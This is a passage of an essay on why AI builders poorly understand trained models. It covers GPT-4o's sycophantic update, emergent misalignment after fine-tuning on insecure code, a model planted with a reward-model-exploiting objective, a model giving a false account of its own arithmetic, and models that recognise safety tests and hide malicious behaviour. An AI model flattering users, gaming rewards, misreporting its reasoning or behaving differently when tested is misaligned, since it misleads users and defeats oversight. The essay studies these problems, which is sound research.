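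Perrow noticed that accident investigators tend to blame the faults they find at a plant, but nobody looks for the same faults at plants that had no accident. Suppose that eight out of ten firms with trading disasters had nobody to check new installations. If the same is true of eight out of ten trading firms overall, this doesn't show that the missing check made a disaster more likely.

A fairer test would choose the systems first, measure how well their builders understood them, and only then see which ones failed. Perrow mentions work by Wolf and Berniker that does part of this. It measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and he says it supports his theory, but it did not measure how well the builders understood the plants. Until somebody measures builders' understanding across a broad sample of systems, the five conditions are reasonable guesses about what helps. The best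 supported is probably the least convenient one, which is that builders learn more about a system when they stop changing it for a while.

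## Why writing the training code does not reveal the trained model

Builders can keep a trained neural network unchanged for as long as they like, run it on the same input repeatedly, go back to any saved version and read every number it calculates. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't see how much water was in the reactor. If builders lacked only information, the people who train networks should understand their machines better than any engineers before them.

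### What engineers write and what training adds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list everything that goes into a trained network. Engineers choose an architecture, which is a formula that turns an input into an output through many simple steps but leaves the weights blank. They collect data and write down an objective, which measures how badly the network does on those data. They also choose the starting weights, usually at random, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights over and over again. A typical rule is

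new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient for a weight measures how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps.

Suppose a shop wants to forecast its sales of tea. The forecast is wx, where x is last week's sales in hundreds of boxes and w is the only weight. The objective is the squared error, (y − wx)², where y is this week's sales in the same unit. Suppose also that the shop sells 100 boxes every week. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the rule raises w to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and so on towards 1. Nobody typed in the 1, but it is easy to see that it means the shop should expect to sell as much as it did last week.

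This no longer holds once there is a second weight. Suppose the forecast is w₁w₂x, so the result of one step feeds into the next. Weights of 2 and 0.5 give the right forecast, and so do −1 and −1, so someone who knows only that w₁ is 2 learns nothing about the forecast. Training is also harder to follow. The gradient of each weight now has the other as a factor, so how fast each one changes depends on the other, and if both start at zero, neither ever changes.

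Large language models have billions of weights in many layers. Engineers train them mostly by having them predict what comes next in text. Unlike Samuel, the engineers define no features. A single weight may affect answers about both tax law and cooking.

Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". Nothing about the training process is hidden, but its parts interact in too many ways for anyone to follow. Engineers can also inspect every training example, but nobody has found a simple description of the whole dataset.

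The two obstacles need different remedies. Better instruments would reveal hidden information, but complexity calls for a shorter description that leaves out most of the detail, as Carnot's formula did for engines. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory for average quantities, including the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size, though they acknowledge that theory still plays little role in practice. A company could not use even a perfect formula for average error to predict whether its next chatbot will flatter people.

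### Is this ignorance "unprecedented"?

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes developers in much the same position as Turing's teacher, who was largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Engineers likewise choose the architecture, the kind of data and the learning rule, but they don't design the mechanisms that emerge inside the model.

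The steam engine and one of Amodei's own footnotes both count against his claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The footnote lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata and several other things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of these are not technology. But people do design cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and the resulting patterns can surprise their designers as much as Turing's programs surprised him.

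Amodei has a better case if he means that builders don't know what the parts of their machine are for. Newcomen could have explained what each part of his engine did, but the engineers who train a language model cannot do this for most of its weights. However, plant and animal breeders were in this position for thousands of years. A farmer who kept the seed from his best wheat selected for results without knowing anything about genes, much as training keeps whatever weights reduce the error.

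The claim is therefore roughly right about machines, but if breeding counts as technology, it is wrong about technology in general. Breeding is a fairly encouraging precedent, because farmers greatly improved their crops without understanding them. But they had a season to look at each new generation, and a bad generation usually affected only their own fields.

### Why one change affects the rest

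Training takes away much of the protection that good interfaces give the builders of ordinary software. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, sums up the problem in the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add or remove an input to a model, or change the values it takes, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. The same goes for changes to the learning rate, the choice of data and nearly every other setting.

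In the tea shop example, the forecast starts with one input, x₁, which is last week's sales according to the old database and has a weight of 1. The shop then installs a new database, and the builders add its figure as a second input, x₂, so the forecast becomes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both databases record the same sales, so any two weights that add up to 1 work perfectly. If the builders retrain the model with both weights starting at 0, the training rule raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The old input's weight has then halved, even though the builders did not change that input.

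The builders could instead have continued from the old model, with w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0. The forecasts would already have been right, so training would have changed nothing. Tests on the shop's sales can't distinguish the two models, or a third that relies only on the new database. The difference shows when somebody switches off the old database and x₁ drops to zero:

| Weight on old input | Weight on new input | Forecast with both databases | Forecast after the old one stops |
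|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 boxes | 0 boxes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 boxes | 50 boxes |
| 0 | 1 | 100 boxes | 100 boxes |

Sculley and colleagues imagined a similar case in which a company changes its product numbers but leaves the old ones in the system. A year later somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model turns out to have relied on them for some products. Correcting an error in the data can also make a model's predictions worse. If the tea shop's database had counted every box twice, training would have settled on a weight of 0.5, and fixing the count would have halved the forecasts.

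Builders can also extend a model by training a second one to correct its output for a slightly different task. The second model depends on the first one's mistakes, so improving the first may make the combination worse. Sculley and colleagues warned that several such layers can reach a deadlock, where improving any one part harms the whole.

Taken literally, the rule is too strong. When the shop continued from its old model, adding an input changed nothing, and many changes to real models presumably have effects too small to matter. Sculley and colleagues drew the rule from long engineering experience and did not measure how often it holds. But builders can rarely tell in advance which changes will affect the rest of the model. As one remedy, Sculley and colleagues recommended removing each input in turn to see how much worse the model gets, which is tedious but possible with a few hundred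 inputs. No comparable list of inputs exists for a chatbot's personality, which depends on everything in its training.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of telling them the truth. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

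To make such an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and engineers decide how much each signal counts.

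The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

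Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 4 points above a flattering one, user feedback favours the flattering answer by 3 points, and another change favours it by 2. If engineers test each change alone, the honest answer still wins, by 1 point or 2. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 1. Separate tests can therefore mislead engineers about the combined result even when the effects simply add up.

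OpenAI tested the combined model on questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and it did well. The safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

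The company's expert testers also talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against the good results, and it released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

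OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It concluded that its test questions had not been broad or deep enough and that the trial with users had not measured the right things. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. One of the trial's measures was how often users pressed thumbs-up. Engineers had just trained the model to earn more of those, so this measure was not an independent test of the new reward.

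OpenAI learned more about its tests than about its model from the episode. It wrote that the changes together "may have" caused the problem, and it did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have shown how much each contributed. It fixed the problem by going back to a version that worked, as Anthropic did with its length limit.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. These changes are sensible, but a test for sycophancy doesn't detect other problems. The goblins that appeared in later models also came from a reward that did more than its designers intended. OpenAI had learned that reward signals can have side effects, but it still didn't know which ones the next signal would have.

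### From insecure code to threats of violence

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer whose code had a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Betley and colleagues expected the model to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

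How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. The best-known figure, about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the questions had produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still a lot for a model whose training examples contained only code. The main control, a model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code, did not become misaligned, so the cause was the content of the examples and not fine-tuning itself.

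Schreiber and Goldstein ran the same comparison on another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They asked it to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

Betley and colleagues had chosen every example and knew the learning rule, but they did not expect the result. Other researchers have since caused the same kind of misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

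### What OpenAI found inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI set out to explain the effect. They first reproduced it by fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same areas did no harm. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion to a user who needed money quickly.

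The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using an interpretability tool that breaks this activity down into about 2.1 million components, called features. They picked out the thousand features that had increased most and added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers. Ten stood out, and the one with the strongest effect normally became active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

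This suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a character who would write such code. The original model had learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning rewards any change that makes insecure code more likely. Training could have changed only how the model writes code, but strengthening that character also makes insecure code more likely. The character gives bad answers about money and friendship as well, so the model starts giving them too.

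The evidence for this explanation is stronger than a correlation, because when the researchers changed the feature, the behaviour changed too. But they called their account plausible, not proven. A single evil character is too simple a picture, because different sets of wrong answers activated different mixtures of the ten features. Several of those features had to do with sarcasm, and the model trained on insecure code differed most from the others.

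After training on only about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well and left about 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggested that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the wider misalignment and leave some of the tendency to write insecure code.

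A builder who watched these features could also notice that a model was changing before its answers became misaligned. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the model still passed the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure.

However, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their case was easy. They already knew what behaviour to look for, it was easy to produce, and the fine-tuning had been brief and narrow. GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder in each respect. Nobody had a test for it, and it came from a broad update with many changes at once.

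### Does the explanation hold for later models?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and found the effect again. They also tried 12 open-weight models, training each one twice with different random choices. Only two became misaligned both times, and these were among the largest. A builder who first tried the training on a small model to save compute would probably have seen nothing wrong.

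They also found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other, and its answers to other questions were still about as good as those of a model trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that builders can prevent emergent misalignment by stopping early. This is useful advice, but their stopping point was the last one at which the difference from secure code was not statistically significant, which does not prove that there was no difference. Builders also have to know to test for misalignment during training. When trained on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

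Better original training data did not prevent the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training text differed in its content about AI. Before fine-tuning, one of them misbehaved much less than the others. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned and gave about equally extreme answers.

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that builders can predict the effect without referring to personas. Before fine-tuning the models, they measured how similar the internal activity for each of 822 test prompts was to the average activity for the harmful training examples. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training examples tended to get the most harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was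 −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

This is progress, because builders can calculate these distances before they train anything. But the reported correlation probably overstates slightly how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. Builders would also most like to know whether a model will become misaligned at all, but the method only predicts which questions will get the worst answers if it does.

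Li and colleagues base their case against personas on other experiments. Models simply told to be evil did not show the same pattern, since the severity of their bad answers had no consistent relation to distance from the training examples. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, cut misalignment by about half on average. The researchers also found the direction in one model's internal activity that was associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. When they removed this direction from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%.

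These results fit poorly with the view that all such training brings out the same evil character. They fit better with the work of Wang and colleagues, who found a different mixture of features for each kind of training. Both accounts may be partly right, since distance may determine where the bad behaviour appears and the features may determine what form it takes. A feature or direction that a builder finds after one kind of training may therefore not be a safe guide to another.

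The repairs are less complete than they first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several and reports that three common ones made misalignment rarer, but that particular prompts, some entirely harmless, could still trigger it. Stopping training early removed the problem in one model but only hid it in another. A builder who sees a misalignment score of 0% after such a repair knows that the model passes the test, but not whether the cause is gone.

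Reading the training data carefully would not always help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, made misaligned by training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though an engineer who checked every line would find only ordinary numbers.

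OpenAI has since tried to use the same kind of generalisation to improve its models, on the idea that training in a few good habits might improve a model's character more broadly, just as training in a narrow fault can worsen it. In June 2026, it reported that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits had improved its models' behaviour beyond those traits. It also reported that its released models had scored increasingly well on the traits, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. But GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit, and OpenAI chose the traits and did the scoring itself.

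## What interpretability and learning theory have recovered

OpenAI's researchers explained emergent misalignment by examining a trained model. Most interpretability research works this way, so builders have a working model before anyone tries to find out how it works. Other researchers look for laws that hold for training any network, which builders could use to learn something about the next model before they train it.

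### How researchers find features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it calculates a long list of numbers for each token. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other layers process the information at each token using units called neurons.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over several of them. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons for three concepts:

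| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chocolate | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three, so it has no single meaning. But anyone with this table can use it as a dictionary and translate activity of −0.5 and 0.87 as "coffee". Because the three rows add up to zero, two parts coffee, one part tea and one part chocolate give the same numbers. Researchers prefer "coffee" alone because they assume that only a few concepts matter at any moment.

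For a real model nobody has the table, so researchers train a second network to find one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they did this at Anthropic. Their second network learns to copy what the original neurons do, using a much larger set of units, the features. Its training minimises

copying error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the copy less accurate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest dictionary had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were typically active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

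The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features lead to one answer. The size of each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them has a size of 2. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the answer. They can usually discard nine tenths of the features and lose about a fifth of the explanation.

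An attribution graph describes a copy of the model, so researchers still have to test it on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

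### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

People who add 36 and 59 on paper usually add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 by working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit at the same time. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

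To check this, the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, which makes sense if it was now adding 9 to 9, giving a last digit of 8, while the path for rough size worked as before. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. They had found the parts that mattered and roughly what each one did, but they could not predict every effect of changing them.

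Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that in training the model learned to add by whatever method gave right answers, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Builders therefore can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

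The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, and a volume's year is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Naur thought that people who have a theory can recognise similar cases, and here the researchers could recognise addition without a plus sign. However, they had found the example by looking at where the feature was active, and they don't know how the model works out that a reference calls for addition.

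### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and said that even these covered only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the company's developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

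One large omission from the graphs is attention. They show what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that was active on option B, but it leaves out the interesting step, which is how the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

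The dictionary also fails to copy some of the original activity. The researchers put the difference into the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. This is often tolerable for ordinary text. But when someone disguised a request for malware with erratic capitals and misspellings, error nodes made up nearly all the activity on the disguised words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This limitation matters because people who attack a model are likely to write strange prompts.

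The features may not match the concepts that builders care about either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split "say during" into narrower cases. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts more finely, so they are not necessarily better.

The researchers also don't always know what a feature means. For addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled many when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as covering all sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. No such check exists for a label such as "harmful request", so it is hard to be confident about it.

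### Searching for a planted objective

A builder may care more about whether a model has a fault than about how it adds. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a fault into a model to see whether other people could find it. The model learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of these flaws was that they scored recipes higher for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged.

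Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability. However, they could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how far they would have got with interpretability alone.

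Lindsey and colleagues traced some answers from a model with this fault. They were surprised that the features for reward-model flaws were active in every conversation with a user, whether or not they were relevant. Asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". Those features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more, and training had apparently connected them directly to chocolate. Suppressing the features for reward-model flaws still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a builder who removed them would leave the direct connection between cooking and chocolate in place.

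This success involved finding a fault that somebody already knew was there. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would quite likely miss an important problem, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous fault and that a search finds a quarter of such faults. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the search misses 75 of them. Of the 975 models in which it finds nothing, 7.7% are dangerous, compared with 10% before the search. If the search found nine faults in ten, the figure would be 1.1%.

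### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic have since found a simpler way to look inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer they calculate

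J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

over a thousand prompts. The average matters because activity in a single prompt may lead to a word only by way of that prompt's particular context. To read the model at some point in a new prompt, they multiply its activity there by J and convert the result into a ranked list of words.

In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer was just the count, but as it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", as well as words about thoughts and consciousness. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code, or had detected that search results contained hidden instructions meant to trick it.

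During some safety evaluations, the lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had identified the situation as a test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out previously unseen malicious behaviour. In those cases, a builder who saw only the original answers would have judged the model too favourably.

Gurnee and colleagues then used what they had learned to change a model. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect how it reasons in others. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained this directly. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

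This is better evidence of understanding than a convincing label, because an explanation led to a new kind of training that worked. I would still be cautious about using this training routinely, because training a model on what it would say about its reasoning may also change what the lens shows, which could make the lens less useful for finding faults.

In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens reveals to the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe and control. Most of the model's processing lies outside what the lens reveals. When researchers suppressed the representations it does reveal, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex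 reasoning. So a builder can use the lens to follow some of a model's deliberate reasoning, but probably not its habits of style.

### Whether builders need a full explanation

Simon and colleagues describe a recent split among researchers between an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific account of what happens inside models, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards the pragmatic camp in late 2025.

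The pragmatists have some good reasons. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge research in which sparse dictionaries performed poorly at practical tasks such as classifying text and steering a model's behaviour. If builders need to understand a model only well enough to do their work, a simple detector for one kind of fault may serve them better than a partial map of 30 million features.

But someone has to know what to look for before they can build a targeted tool. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simple methods can often test a hypothesis about a model, and that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have built a tool to detect goblins before the goblins appeared. It therefore seems sensible to use broad searches to find possible faults, then check for them with specific tests that take little compute. The Jacobian lens is useful for both, because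 it takes fairly little compute and doesn't require anyone to guess the fault first.

Simon and colleagues make the more basic criticism that interpretability remains largely qualitative and relies heavily on human judgement. The field has no agreed definition of a mechanism. It also assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activity and that only a few matter at once, but nobody has established when these assumptions hold. Two research teams could interpret the same graph differently and have no formal rule for deciding which interpretation was right.

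### What scaling laws predict

The laws of training are more precise, but they say less about what a model will do. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. For size, with enough of the other two, the law has the form

L = A / N^α

N is the number of weights, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models of the same general design. L is the loss, the average of −ln p over a large sample of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

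Suppose that α is 0.1 and that a model with a billion weights has a loss of 3. (These values are only for illustration.) Each tenfold increase in size then cuts the loss by about 21%:

| Weights | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 1.89 | 15% |

A company that has trained the first two models can forecast the loss of the third before paying to train it. It can also estimate how expensive progress will be, because halving the loss takes a model about 1,000 times as large.

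The company can't tell from the forecast what the third model will be able to do. Suppose that in a million tokens of text, 100 are the answers to sums. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1% to giving them 99%, it has learned to add, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A company could predict the loss correctly to two decimal places and still not know whether its model would learn to add, or whether it would have a fault that shows up in one conversation in 10,000.

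Nobody yet knows why the loss follows this kind of law, or can reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the network's design. In this respect scaling laws are more like the Stanford propeller measurements than Carnot's theory. Engineers can use them within the range they have measured, but they have no theory that predicts where the laws will stop working.

### Settings that carry over from small models to large

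Theory has helped more with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, η. In the tea shop's forecast, a rate of 0.1 moved the weight steadily towards 1. With a rate of 1.1, the weight would jump from 0 to 2.2, then to −0.44, then to 2.73, landing further from 1 each time.

Engineers can't afford to try many learning rates on their largest models, and with the usual way of setting up a network, the best rate falls as the network gets wider (that is, as it gets more neurons in each layer). Researchers dealt with this by writing the rate as

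η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and working out mathematically what would happen in an infinitely wide network. With some choices of c and the other scaling factors, the network's internal features hardly change during training. With others they keep adapting to the data, which is what engineers want. If they use the second kind, the best η₀ stays nearly the same as the network grows.

Suppose the best learning rate is inversely proportional to a network's width (c = −1), and the best rate for a network 256 neurons wide is 0.008. A network 16 times as wide, with 4,096 neurons, should then use 0.0005. If the cost of training grows with the square of the width, engineers can test 20 rates on the small network for about 8% of the cost of training the large one once. Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics describes very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical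 sizes.

Theory also explains part of what happens during training. A learning rate is too high when it exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the error, a measure of how sharply the error bends as the weights change. The tea shop's error has a curvature of 2, so any rate above 1 fails. In a large network, the curvature changes during training. In the simplest kind of training, which uses all the data at every step, the curvature typically rises until it is close to 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there. Researchers can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but less well why it rises.

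### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginning of a science they call learning mechanics. They admit that engineers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error. They also answer several objections to the whole project.

They reply to the complaint that people have looked for such a theory for decades without success by pointing out that large networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and other sciences also took decades. These are fair reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence that the theory exists. They agree that a theory of an entire language model is a long way off, but point out that theories of its parts can be useful in the meantime, and the work on learning rates supports this.

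Another objection is that a theory of a model's weights is too detailed to capture its behaviour, which is what matters. They answer that people will have to study networks at several levels, much as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. I think this largely concedes the objection where builders are concerned, because the faults that surprised OpenAI and Anthropic were faults of behaviour, and learning mechanics is the level furthest from behaviour.

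Some people also doubt that the work is worthwhile, because AI systems may soon understand themselves better than we do. Simon and colleagues expect people to stay involved in the most important discoveries for some time, and argue that human oversight will need a theory that people can follow. The second argument is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. If an AI system worked out a complete theory of its successor, the builders would still have to learn that theory before they understood the successor any better.

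### Whether the knowledge outlives the model

A dictionary of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features is of little direct use for a later model. The new model has different weights, so researchers have to train another dictionary and label its features. They also have to recalculate the Jacobian lens for each model, though this takes much less work.

More general findings may still hold for later models. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in a small research model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other groups had already found similar shortcuts in other language models. *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model from outside Anthropic. Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways, and more so as they get larger and better, but they add that recent work found this depends heavily on how researchers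 measure similarity. For now, a finding about an old model is a good guess about a new one, but a builder should check it before relying on it.

Such checks take time. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a partial study of one small model, came out five months after the model did. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly two every five months.

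This comparison may somewhat overstate the problem, because an update can leave much of a model unchanged. But a company that stops to study a model risks losing ground to competitors. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. A company only slightly ahead of its rivals has much less time for that work.

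In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about a full diagnostic scan for AI, which he would bet on within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's researchers had found about 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, and he estimated that even a small one might contain a billion or more.

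As of October 2026, the Jacobian lens is real progress towards the goal of detecting most faults in AI models, but the published evidence still consists mostly of individual successes. To show that it can detect most faults, Anthropic would have to plant many different ones, ask people who don't know what they are to search for them, and count how many they find. Even that count would leave out the kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

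The faults that reached users this year give little reason to think the goal is close. OpenAI traced the goblins through its training records, and Anthropic found its harmful length limit by deleting lines from a prompt and running tests. Neither company reported finding the problem by looking inside the model.

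## What programmers retain of code that an AI wrote for them

The software around a trained model should be easier to understand than the model itself, partly because people have traditionally written it. But programmers now ask AI models to write a growing share of their code. If Naur was right that programmers learn a program by writing it, they should know less about code an AI wrote for them than about code they wrote by hand. They should still know more than a stranger, since they described the task, saw the result and decided to keep it.

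### Finding planted errors

Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig tested both predictions in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave 35 students, university staff and professional developers three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task by hand and one with help from a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task was done in which way, so that an easy task would not favour one way of working. They didn't tell participants that they would test comprehension, because people who expect a test may study their code more closely than usual.

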